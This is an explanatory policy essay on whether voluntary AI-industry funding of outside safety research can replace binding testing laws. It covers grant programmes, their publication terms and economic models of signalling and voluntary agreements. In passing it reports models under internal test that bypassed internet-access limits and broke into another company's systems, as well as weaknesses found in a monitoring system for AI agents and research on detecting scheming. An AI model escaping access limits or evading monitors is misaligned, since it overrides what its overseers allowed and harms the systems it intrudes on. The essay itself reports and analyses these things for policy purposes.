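# Can voluntary industry funding of outside AI safety research replace binding regulation or testing requirements?

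## What is being compared: research funding and binding requirements

AI companies fund part of external safety research, which is research by people they do not employ on preventing harm from AI. The largest funders are frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They provide money, computing credits or access to models. This funding is voluntary in that no law requires it and a developer can withdraw it.

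A binding requirement is a legal duty that applies to every company in its scope, with consequences for violating it. A testing requirement is a binding requirement to test a system against a stated standard, usually before release. A government can impose such duties or leave AI safety to companies and the researchers they fund. People disagree about whether the second approach can replace the first.

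Events in 2026 sharpened the disagreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how models under internal test at OpenAI bypassed limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At the end of September, the heads of six companies signed a document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document signalled that the government would not regulate for now, and it listed steps the companies would take voluntarily, including work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Such a pledge is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise by a company about its future conduct that no AI-specific law compels. NPR also reported that the balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess is lopsided, and that evaluators'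 tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world. Supporters of binding rules can cite the imbalance of power as a reason to pass a law, while supporters of voluntary funding can cite the immature science as a reason to pay for more research before writing one.

### The forms of outside support

An open research grant leaves the researcher the most freedom, at least when the company gives its money to a fund that somebody else runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute created one such fund, the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, charities and companies for projects ranging from complexity theory to cognitive science. OpenAI, one of the contributors, states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one.

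Computing credits let a researcher run experiments on a company's models without paying for them. The company has more say over the subject of this research. Anthropic, for example, offers free credits for safety topics "that we consider high priority" (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). OpenAI's credits work only on models that the public can already use, which limits the safety work they can support (*Researcher Access Program FAQ*).

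Developers can also give outside researchers access that credits cannot buy, such as access to a model before its release or to a version without its safety refusals. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to try forthcoming models, but OpenAI reserved the right to interrupt or cancel the service. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers generally decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked in March 2024 for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

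Paid evaluation has a different purpose from research funding. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body assesses a model or a company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes outside teams that test a model by their own methods, reviewers who check the company's experiments, and subject experts who try the model on tasks from their own field. OpenAI offers all of them payment or credits, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. It also reviews and approves what they publish.

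An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its internal systems. Charnock and colleagues' standard is access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work, including access to staff and documents. The argument for embedding evaluators is that outside testers never encounter some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that the Hugging Face incident arose well before outsiders usually see a model, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran the first pilot in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

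"Embedded" describes where an evaluator works, not who pays. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, while the nonprofits it is discussing pilots with would use their own funds. Embedded evaluators also do not necessarily provide an outside view. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, is OpenAI's own researchers.

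Grants and credits mostly produce general knowledge, such as a method, measurement or theorem that anyone can use, while an evaluation produces a verdict on one system. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that such a verdict should cover only the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined. A new version needs a new evaluation, and a model that drafts emails safely may still be a poor judge of job applicants. General knowledge stays useful for longer and applies to more systems, but nobody can tell from it whether a particular product is safe.

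Testing bodies connect research funding with binding requirements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives them the task of turning safety research into repeatable tests, reports and certificates. An audit is an outside check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good audit or safety case provides assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim about a system, along with the evidence that supports it.

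### What a binding requirement does

A law on AI safety can do four things. It can produce information by making companies run tests they would otherwise skip. It can apply to every company in its scope, including reluctant ones. It can compel disclosure, so that unwelcome results reach a regulator or the public. And it can stop a release or punish a breach.

Few laws do all of this. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a California statute of September 2026 creates a state designation for outside evaluators but does not require any developer to use a designated evaluator. The table therefore compares the forms of support with a testing requirement that does all of it.

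| | Produces information | Applies to every company | Compels disclosure | Can stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open research grant | Yes, general methods and findings | No, though anyone may use the results | No | No |
| Computing credits | Yes, mostly on released models | No | No | No |
| Model access | Yes, sometimes on unreleased models | No, only the developer that opens its models | No | No |
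| Paid evaluation | Yes, on one version of one system | No, only developers that agree to it | Only what the contract allows | No |
| Embedded evaluation | Yes, on internal practice too | No, only developers that host it | Only what the contract allows, often more | No |
| Testing requirement | Yes, if a sound test exists | Yes, within its scope | Yes | Yes |

Voluntary support does best in the first column. The law also depends on other people's work there, because a duty to test can't be met if nobody knows how to run the test.

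An industry norm can partly match a law's reach across companies. Apollo Research argues that outside assessors can spread their expertise over several developers only if assessment becomes the norm, rather than a one-off arrangement with a single willing company. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked all frontier companies to admit independent evaluators. But a company can ignore a norm. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. Every major developer except xAI belonged to the forum when the article appeared.

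A contract can secure real disclosure, but only within the limits the company accepts. Those limits can be detailed, as in the terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. A regulator with the power to demand documents would not need to negotiate such terms.

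A "No" in the last column does not rule out influence. An evaluator can embarrass a company, and OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its release decisions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to a company's board and, if other routes fail, to a government body. Even then, only the board or the government could order a stop. California used a power that no grant recipient has when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control".

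### Substitute, complement and crowding out

Two things are substitutes when they do the same job, so that having one reduces the need for the other. They are complements when each makes the other work better. Let F be the harm that funding prevents on its own, L the harm that a law prevents on its own, and B the harm that the two prevent together. Funding and law are substitutes if B is less than F + L, and complements if B is greater. Replacement is a stronger claim than substitution because it requires F to be at least as large as L. A bicycle, for example, is a substitute for a car because it reduces the need for one, but it cannot replace a car for carrying heavy loads.

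Crowding out occurs when voluntary action weakens support for a law by making the law seem unnecessary. It concerns the chance that a legislature passes the law, which the size of F, L and B does not determine. People often confuse the question of whether funding could do what a law does with the question of whether funding makes a law less likely.

Funding can make a law more effective and still leave the public worse off, if it also makes the law less likely to pass. As an invented example, suppose that funding alone prevents 1 unit of harm (F), a law alone prevents 5 (L), and both together prevent 8 (B). Funding and law are then complements, because 8 is more than 1 + 5. Suppose also that the law has a 50% chance of passing without funding, so the expected harm prevented is 2.5. If companies fund research and legislators then feel less need to act, the chance might fall to 20%. The expected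 harm prevented would then be 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.4, slightly less than without funding. If the chance fell only to 40%, the figure would be 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1, or 3.8. Funding might also make a law more likely, for instance by giving legislators a workable test to write into it.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Alder funds a university team to work on detecting dangerous behaviour in AI agents, such as copying confidential files to an outside server. Existing monitors catch 60 out of 100 cases that the team plants, and the team's new monitor catches 90. The team publishes its method, and Alder installs the monitor. A rival, Birch, reads the paper but doesn't install the monitor, because it would slow Birch's agents down and use computing time.

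The grant has done the first job well, but the figure of 90 comes from planted cases in a university laboratory, and nobody has yet measured how the monitor performs on Alder's own agents. An evaluator could measure that at Alder if the company gave them access.

The grant does not oblige Birch to do anything. If anything, competition now discourages use of the better monitor, since Alder bears a cost that Birch avoids. The team cannot make Birch reveal how many dangerous actions its old monitor misses, and Birch may not know. Outsiders also have only Alder's word that it runs the new monitor on all of its agents. If one of Birch's agents then leaks a hospital's records, the team can only publish another paper. The hospital may be able to sue for damages under ordinary law, but only after the leak, whereas a regulator enforcing a testing requirement could have delayed Birch's release.

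Yet the regulator would have had trouble without the team. Before the grant, a statute could hardly have required more than "adequate monitoring", and Birch's lawyers would have said that 60 out of 100 was adequate. After it, the regulator can specify a test and set a minimum score of, say, 85. In this case the research and the law are complements. With the same discovery, however, legislators might instead look at Alder, conclude that the industry is handling the problem, and drop the bill. This is crowding out, and it would leave Birch's monitor at 60.

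### The two main positions

One position holds that voluntary funding can signal a developer's commitment to safety but cannot replace binding law. People who hold it can welcome every grant and still want the law passed now. Paying outsiders to look for its faults may well show that a developer takes safety seriously, because the expense would not be worthwhile for a developer that didn't. But the developer remains free to change its mind, and the public learns nothing about developers that never pay. Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which largely control what evaluators test and what they release. That goodwill is weakest under commercial pressure, when it is most needed. AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* similarly argued in 2024 that profit motives erode companies' own safety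 policies and that a company can break them without serious consequences. On this view, voluntary action can also delay legislation. Kak and Myers West, the directors of the AI Now Institute, said that a series of closed forums on AI in the US Senate had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and that the resulting proposals were no substitute for enforceable law.

The other position holds that the funding produces the methods, measurements and findings on which a rule or a purchase can rest, and that nobody can write a good rule without them. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A testing requirement passed now could fix a bad test in law, and companies would then spend their effort on passing it. Developers have the money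 and models needed for better tests, and outsiders have ideas that developers lack. OpenAI concedes that large laboratories have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and wants outside work that would still matter if today's main methods failed. Aviation is a precedent for letting practice come first. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, traces its strict safety rules to decades of industry experience and voluntary standards, which governments gradually turned into law. On this view, a legislature that waits for the research gets a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check.

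## Who pays for outside safety research, how much and on what terms

Governments, charities and AI companies all pay for external safety research, often through the same fund. The conditions on the money matter as much as the amount, because a researcher with a small grant and full freedom to publish may tell the public more than one with a large grant and a company's veto over the results.

### The Alignment Project

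The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, is among the largest of its kind. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and four other backers joined, and the total rose to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). The institute now lists 16 backers, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. Some of the support is in kind, including up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also backs the fund.

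Applicants first submit a short outline. The Institute judges its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spend about a month improving their proposal with an expert whom the Institute calls a research sponsor. A separate panel assesses the finished proposals, so that nobody judges work they helped to write, and a selection board decides which to fund. In the first round the Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners are in eight countries, according to Granted, a website that lists research grants. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 of them.

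Many of the projects have little to do with any company's next product. Economists at Yale and MIT are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what happens if designers deliberately make it forget things. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make a model's behaviour easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A company under pressure to release its next model might not pay its own staff to do this work.

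OpenAI's claim to have no influence on selection is believable for the first round, because shortlisted applicants had to submit full proposals by mid-October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant. But under the first-round rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the Institute may set their own terms. OpenAI's restraint is therefore voluntary, and another funder, or OpenAI in a later round, could decide to influence selection.

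The UK government, like the companies backing the fund, has an interest in the outcome. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that lack of trust is one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The field is also small enough for roles to overlap. For example, Yoshua Bengio, one of the fund's advisers, founded LawZero. The Institute says it takes conflicts of interest into account when assessing applications.

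The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, runs the application process. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant. The Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the main terms. Researchers own what they produce, but the fund gets a free licence to use it. Any limits on publication depend on the project and on which backer funds it. The fund pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report their progress, so a small team may need other money to get started. If a team cannot finish, the funder may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Companies can also apply, but they may receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

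When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August, it said on the fund's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Researchers could not count on a second round, even though the fund had a government body at its centre and 16 backers.

### Who chooses the research

The AI Safety Fund was more independent of the industry when it began in October 2023 than it is now. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors gave it more than $10 million. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it "independently", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. The forum has managed the fund itself since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*, so an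 industry body now decides which outsiders get money to study the industry's products.

The change has not obviously made the research less probing. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a SecureBio project to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and an Apollo Research project to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goal. However, the fund invited these proposals in late 2024, while Meridian still ran it, so the next round will be a better test of the forum's choices. The forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent problems.

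Several backers can also choose projects together. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) announced up to $10 million to study how large numbers of AI agents behave when they interact. The other backers are Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British public research agency. Schmidt Sciences handles the applications, and the backers consider them jointly. The topics grew out of papers by three of the backers, including Google DeepMind, so a researcher who thinks those papers address the wrong questions starts at a disadvantage. However, the selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* favour problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve, which makes it harder for a company to use the programme to get its ordinary product research done cheaply.

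OpenAI keeps more control over the $5 million it offered in September 2026 for research on how AI affects teenagers. Under the terms in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), the company sets the priorities, and a panel of "internal experts and advisors" reviews the proposals. Reviewers consider how well a project complements OpenAI's own research, and they may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. That preference could steer money towards questions that help OpenAI improve its product, but it could also produce evidence about a chatbot that many teenagers use. OpenAI does tell reviewers to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, even if those findings reflect badly on AI companies.

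### Who controls publication

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers researchers credits worth up to $50,000 for safety work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive later changes to a model, but researchers can propose others. The company claims no ownership of the results and encourages researchers to publish them.

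The contract is stricter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) requires researchers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything that uses its materials or refers to it. Since the credits pay for the company's own service, this condition would cover almost every project. The contract sets no deadline for approval and does not specify grounds for refusal. A company has a legitimate reason to see some findings early, because a paper on defeating a safeguard could help attackers. A fixed delay of, say, 90 days would serve that purpose without giving the company a veto.

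OpenAI accepted much better terms for the $2 million it pledged in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children than it set for its own programme on teenagers. The network belongs to an international coalition whose charter OpenAI signed. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* says that research teams control their own conclusions and that the network will publish negative and inconclusive results. The programme on teenagers encourages publication but doesn't require it. It does require a progress update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report to OpenAI. If the researchers decide not to publish, the company may learn of a harm that the public never hears about. OpenAI agreed to the two sets of terms within about two months of each other, so a large developer can evidently accept a promise to publish everything.

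Neither the Alignment Project nor the multi-agent programme lets recipients spend its money on lobbying, and the multi-agent programme also excludes research that mainly advocates a specific policy or law. Such restrictions are common in government and charitable grants. A grant can therefore pay for the test a law would need, but a campaign to pass the law needs other funding.

### Cash, credits and the length of support

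Thinking Machines gives safety researchers computing credits, which cannot pay salaries and expire after 12 months. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, since it sets the price of its own service. It will not cover a university's overheads, and it can end a researcher's participation for any breach of the terms, which it can change at any time. It was more generous to researchers working on interactivity, the ability of a model to communicate with people in real time. According to Granted, it offered $100,000 for each of those projects, plus $25,000 in credits.

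Cash grants may also be short. The multi-agent programme funds projects of one to two years, with up to $1 million for the most ambitious. Schmidt Sciences usually pays such awards one year at a time, and the next year's money depends on progress "among other factors". It can pay several years in advance where a law or a university's hiring rules require it. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which gives outsiders a stipend, technical support and access to models, lasts only six months, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). That is long enough to run an experiment on a current model, but too short to follow a group of users for several years or give a new research team secure jobs.

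The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, plans to give far more. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but he does not say how much will go to each. If model safety received a quarter of $130 million, it would get $32.5 million, nearly as much as the entire Alignment Project. The foundation says its model safety work will include independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research.

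The table compares the programmes. "Not announced" means that the funder's announcement gives no rule.

| Programme | Sum | Form | Who chooses topics and projects | Who may publish | Can the funder withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Cash, credits, expert help, some investment | The Institute sets priorities; a panel and board choose; funders may add their own scores | Depends on the project and the source of its money | Yes, if a team cannot finish; no promise of another round |
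| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Cash | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | Not announced | Not announced |
| Multi-agent programme | Up to $10 million | Cash, usually one year at a time | The backers jointly | Researchers normally own their results; a backer may add conditions | Yes, after each year |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 each | Credits | The company alone; topics are open | Researchers, with the company's written approval in most cases | Yes, after a breach; credits expire after 12 months |
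| OpenAI teen research | $5 million | Cash | OpenAI and its advisers | Researchers, who need not publish | Depends on each grant agreement |
| OpenAI contribution to children's research | $2 million | Contribution to a research network | The network, under a shared charter | Research teams control conclusions; the network publishes all findings | Not announced |
| OpenAI Foundation resilience grants | Over $130 million across four areas | Grants | The foundation | Not announced | Not announced |

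### How much $7.5 million is to OpenAI

Sherwood News reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning what it would take in over a year if its pace at the time continued, had passed $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is about 0.04% of $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $7.5 million in a little over three hours and about $55 million in a day. The whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used.

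With the $5 million for research on teenagers and the $2 million for research on children, the total is $14.5 million, or between six and seven hours of OpenAI's revenue. The company could clearly afford to give many times more, so the gift is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety.

However, the percentage leaves out most of what OpenAI does about safety, including employing its own safety researchers and giving outsiders credits and access to models. It is also a share of revenue, not profit, and a company that spends more than it earns has to raise every extra dollar from investors. The percentage doesn't measure the value of the research either, because a mathematician with a year's salary might find a method that every developer uses, while a much larger programme might find nothing.

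The same $7.5 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund. OpenAI would save almost nothing by leaving, but the fund would lose enough money for about 12 average projects. OpenAI is therefore more likely to stop giving because of a change of strategy or an embarrassing result than because of financial trouble. The fund has some protection that a researcher funded entirely by one company lacks, because OpenAI is only one of 16 backers and does not run the selection.

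### Philanthropy that depends on AI companies' shares

A research group can refuse money from AI companies and still depend on their success. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of this kind is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding increasingly rises and falls with what investors think AI companies are worth.

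This is truer of the money that donors expect than of the money they have already spent. Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began by giving away the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz made at Facebook. That fortune came from a social network, although Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops AI too. Coefficient was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes a plan to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months, which is more than five times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

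The next wave of money would come from fortunes made in AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public, which would make it easier for their owners to sell shares and fund their pledges. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. AI safety would get only part of this money, since the donors' favourite causes range from AI safety to shrimp welfare (Semafor, 2026, *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy*).

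The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct financial stake in an AI company. Ransohoff reports that the foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion in May 2026. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $22 billion, nearly as much as the $25 billion Zaremba says it will eventually spend on AI resilience and medical research combined.

The money could disappear suddenly. Charities in this field remember FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 wiped out the wealth of a major donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. If AI shares crashed, safety groups could lose their grants just as developers were cutting their own safety staff. Tying funding to the industry's fortunes can also help, since a boom in AI would increase the budget for studying its risks when that work was most urgent.

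The other danger is a conflict of interest. Suppose a safety group finds that a common kind of AI agent can't be monitored reliably, and legislators respond by delaying new releases. The developers' shares fall, which reduces how much the group's donor can give next year. Even if the donor never interferes, a group that wants its grant renewed may choose questions less likely to hurt the donor financially, and outsiders wouldn't know which studies it had avoided.

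Donors can weaken both effects by selling their AI shares early and investing the money elsewhere. They can also give a group several years of funding at once, so it doesn't have to ask for more soon after an unwelcome finding. A compulsory fee on developers would still raise less money if the industry shrank, but no company or donor could cancel it because of what the researchers found.

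## Theory: when a voluntary payment is a signal and when it delays a law

An AI developer knows how carefully it works, but customers, legislators and potential recruits mostly don't, so they have to judge it by what they can see, including the research it pays for. Economists have modelled what such payments can reveal and how companies use voluntary action to prevent or delay a law. Most of these models concern job applicants and polluting factories, so they need some adjustment to apply to AI.

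### When an action separates careful companies from careless ones

A costly signal is an action that shows a hidden quality because it costs those who lack the quality more than it is worth to them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could recognise productive applicants before hiring them. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education doesn't change a worker's value to the employer, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting effort as well as money.

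Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least y* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching it costs less productive workers y* and more productive workers half that. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by reaching it, so the employer is right to believe that educated workers are more productive. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

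The same reasoning applies to a company that wants people to believe it is careful. An action separates careful companies from careless ones if being believed is worth more than the action costs a careful company but less than it would cost a careless one.

Suppose a company gains 100 from being believed, through better sales, easier hiring and less suspicion from legislators. A research grant costs either kind of company 7.5. Both come out 92.5 ahead by paying, so both pay, and outsiders can't tell them apart. A bigger grant would not separate them, because both would still pay 90 and neither would pay 110.

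Now suppose a company can instead let outsiders study its systems and publish whatever they find. A damaging finding would cost the company 200. The chance of such a finding is 2.5% at the careful company and 75% at the careless one, so the expected costs are 5 and 150. The careful company gains 95 by agreeing, but the careless one would lose 50, so it refuses. Outsiders can therefore infer from a refusal that the company is careless.

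This signal fails if the company can block damaging findings. Blocking nine out of ten cuts the careless company's expected cost from 150 to 15, so it will agree too. Outsiders can therefore learn more from whether the company has a right to approve publications, as in Thinking Machines Lab's grant contract, than from the size of the grant. The signal can also fail if being believed is worth too much to the company. If it were worth 200, the careless company would risk full publication despite the expected cost of 150.

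AI companies differ from Spence's job applicants in two ways. First, an employer eventually learns how productive a worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about education, but the public may learn how careful a developer is only after a serious accident. A mistaken belief that grants indicate care could therefore last for years. Second, Spence's applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, while developers deal with the same customers and governments repeatedly. A developer that expects to need their trust later has a reason to tell the truth now, at least about things they can eventually check.

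A grant can still carry a little information, because a careful company may want the research itself, while a careless one gets only the publicity. If the careful company values the findings at 5, its net cost is 2.5 instead of 7.5. The grant would then distinguish the two only if being believed were worth between 2.5 and 7.5. Here it is worth 100, so both companies would make the grant.

A grant also shows that somebody at the company has paid attention to the field, and it can build useful relationships. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, began talking to an OpenAI employee in May 2025 about AI models that might help attackers. Those conversations led to a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation for detecting outbreaks. Such relationships can help researchers and developers warn each other of dangers, even if the grant doesn't prove how careful the developer is.

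### Acting before a law arrives

A company may also act voluntarily because it fears a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that negotiates with a polluter while a legislature might pass a law. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, gives the polluter's decision rule in this kind of game. The polluter accepts a voluntary deal if it costs no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that the law passes.

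Suppose the law would cost the company 100. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the company will accept voluntary costs of up to 30. If the chance is 5%, it will accept only up to 5. An earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), likewise found that a stronger threat generally produces larger voluntary cuts in pollution. A legislator who drops a bill because companies are already acting may therefore remove the companies' reason to act.

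A regulator can have good reasons to accept less than the law would require. In an exercise in the lecture notes, a proposed law has an even chance of passing and would require 40 units of pollution cuts at a cost of 20 each. Voluntary cuts cost only 10 each because the company can choose its own method. The company would agree to as many as 40 units, and the regulator would accept as few as 10, because a cheap and certain cut can be worth as much as an even chance of a larger, more expensive one. The agreed cut could fall anywhere between 10 and 40 units, depending on who bargains better.

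Research grants fit this model imperfectly. In the model, a deal removes the threat of a law, and voluntary cuts reduce pollution as much as compulsory ones. A research grant doesn't in itself make any product safer, and no legislature has promised to drop a bill in return. A company should therefore compare the size of the grant with how much it lowers the expected cost of a law. If a grant of 7.5 lowers the chance of a law costing 100 from 0.30 to 0.20, the expected saving is 10, which is more than the grant. If the chance falls only to 0.25, the expected saving is 5, and the company needs some other reason to give.

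When an industry has several companies, each would prefer that the others pay, because all of them benefit if the law never passes. Segerson and Miceli found that this makes a voluntary agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have a reason to take part, while the rest avoid regulation without paying.

### When forestalling a law helps the public

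In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily to prevent a campaign for a law. In their 1998 working paper, companies first choose how much to cut. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for more. If they do, both sides lobby and the result determines the law. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

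Campaigning is expensive, so companies can prevent a campaign by offering less than the law would have required. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 7, the public is better off than it would be with the campaign and the law.

Maxwell and colleagues prove that companies and consumers both gain when voluntary pollution cuts prevent a law, provided that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. Under that condition, consumers who still campaigned after the cuts would be better off, with cleaner air, than if the companies had done nothing. If they choose not to campaign, they must prefer the voluntary cuts to what campaigning would bring.

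The public can lose if voluntary action weakens its ability to campaign, as a well-publicised research programme might by persuading a campaign's donors that the problem is being dealt with. The public also gains little if organising is so difficult that companies have nothing to fear and so no reason to make voluntary cuts. Even when the proof holds, it only compares voluntary action with the law that lobbying would have produced. Maxwell and colleagues show that such a law is usually too weak, because consumers are harder to organise than companies, and that voluntary action can leave protection even further from the best level than the law would.

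The model also assumes that a company can't reverse its voluntary cuts, for instance because it has built them into a factory, but an AI company can stop giving grants. In the example above, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the companies keep up their protection once the campaign has dissolved. The protection is worth 3.5 to the public on average, less than the 6 the public would have gained by campaigning. A multi-year contract that the company cannot cancel comes closer to meeting the model's assumption than an annual grant does.

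Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was not regulated in the United States. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with more members of conservation groups per head had lower releases relative to industrial output. This is consistent with companies responding to the threat of a law, although the lack of data from before 1987 makes it hard to know what started the decline. The data came from reports that a federal law required companies to make, so the voluntary cuts took place under a binding disclosure requirement that let the public see which companies were making them.

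A weak voluntary scheme can also result from political failure rather than cause it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to weak agreements when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the probability of a law as a result of politics, while simpler models take it as given. So if there is a voluntary AI commitment and no AI law, we can't conclude that the commitment stopped the law. The companies' lobbying or a government's dislike of regulation might explain both.

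### Safety knowledge as a public good

Published safety research is what economists call a public good. One company can use a finding without using it up, and the company that paid for the research can't keep its rivals from reading it.

Companies tend to underfund safety research that also benefits others. Suppose a study costs 30 and would be worth 20 to each of five developers. Together they would gain 100, but none of them will pay 30 to gain 20. The public would also benefit from fewer accidents, but no developer earns anything from that benefit. A shared fund helps because each developer pays only 6 if all five split the cost, but each would still be better off if the other four paid.

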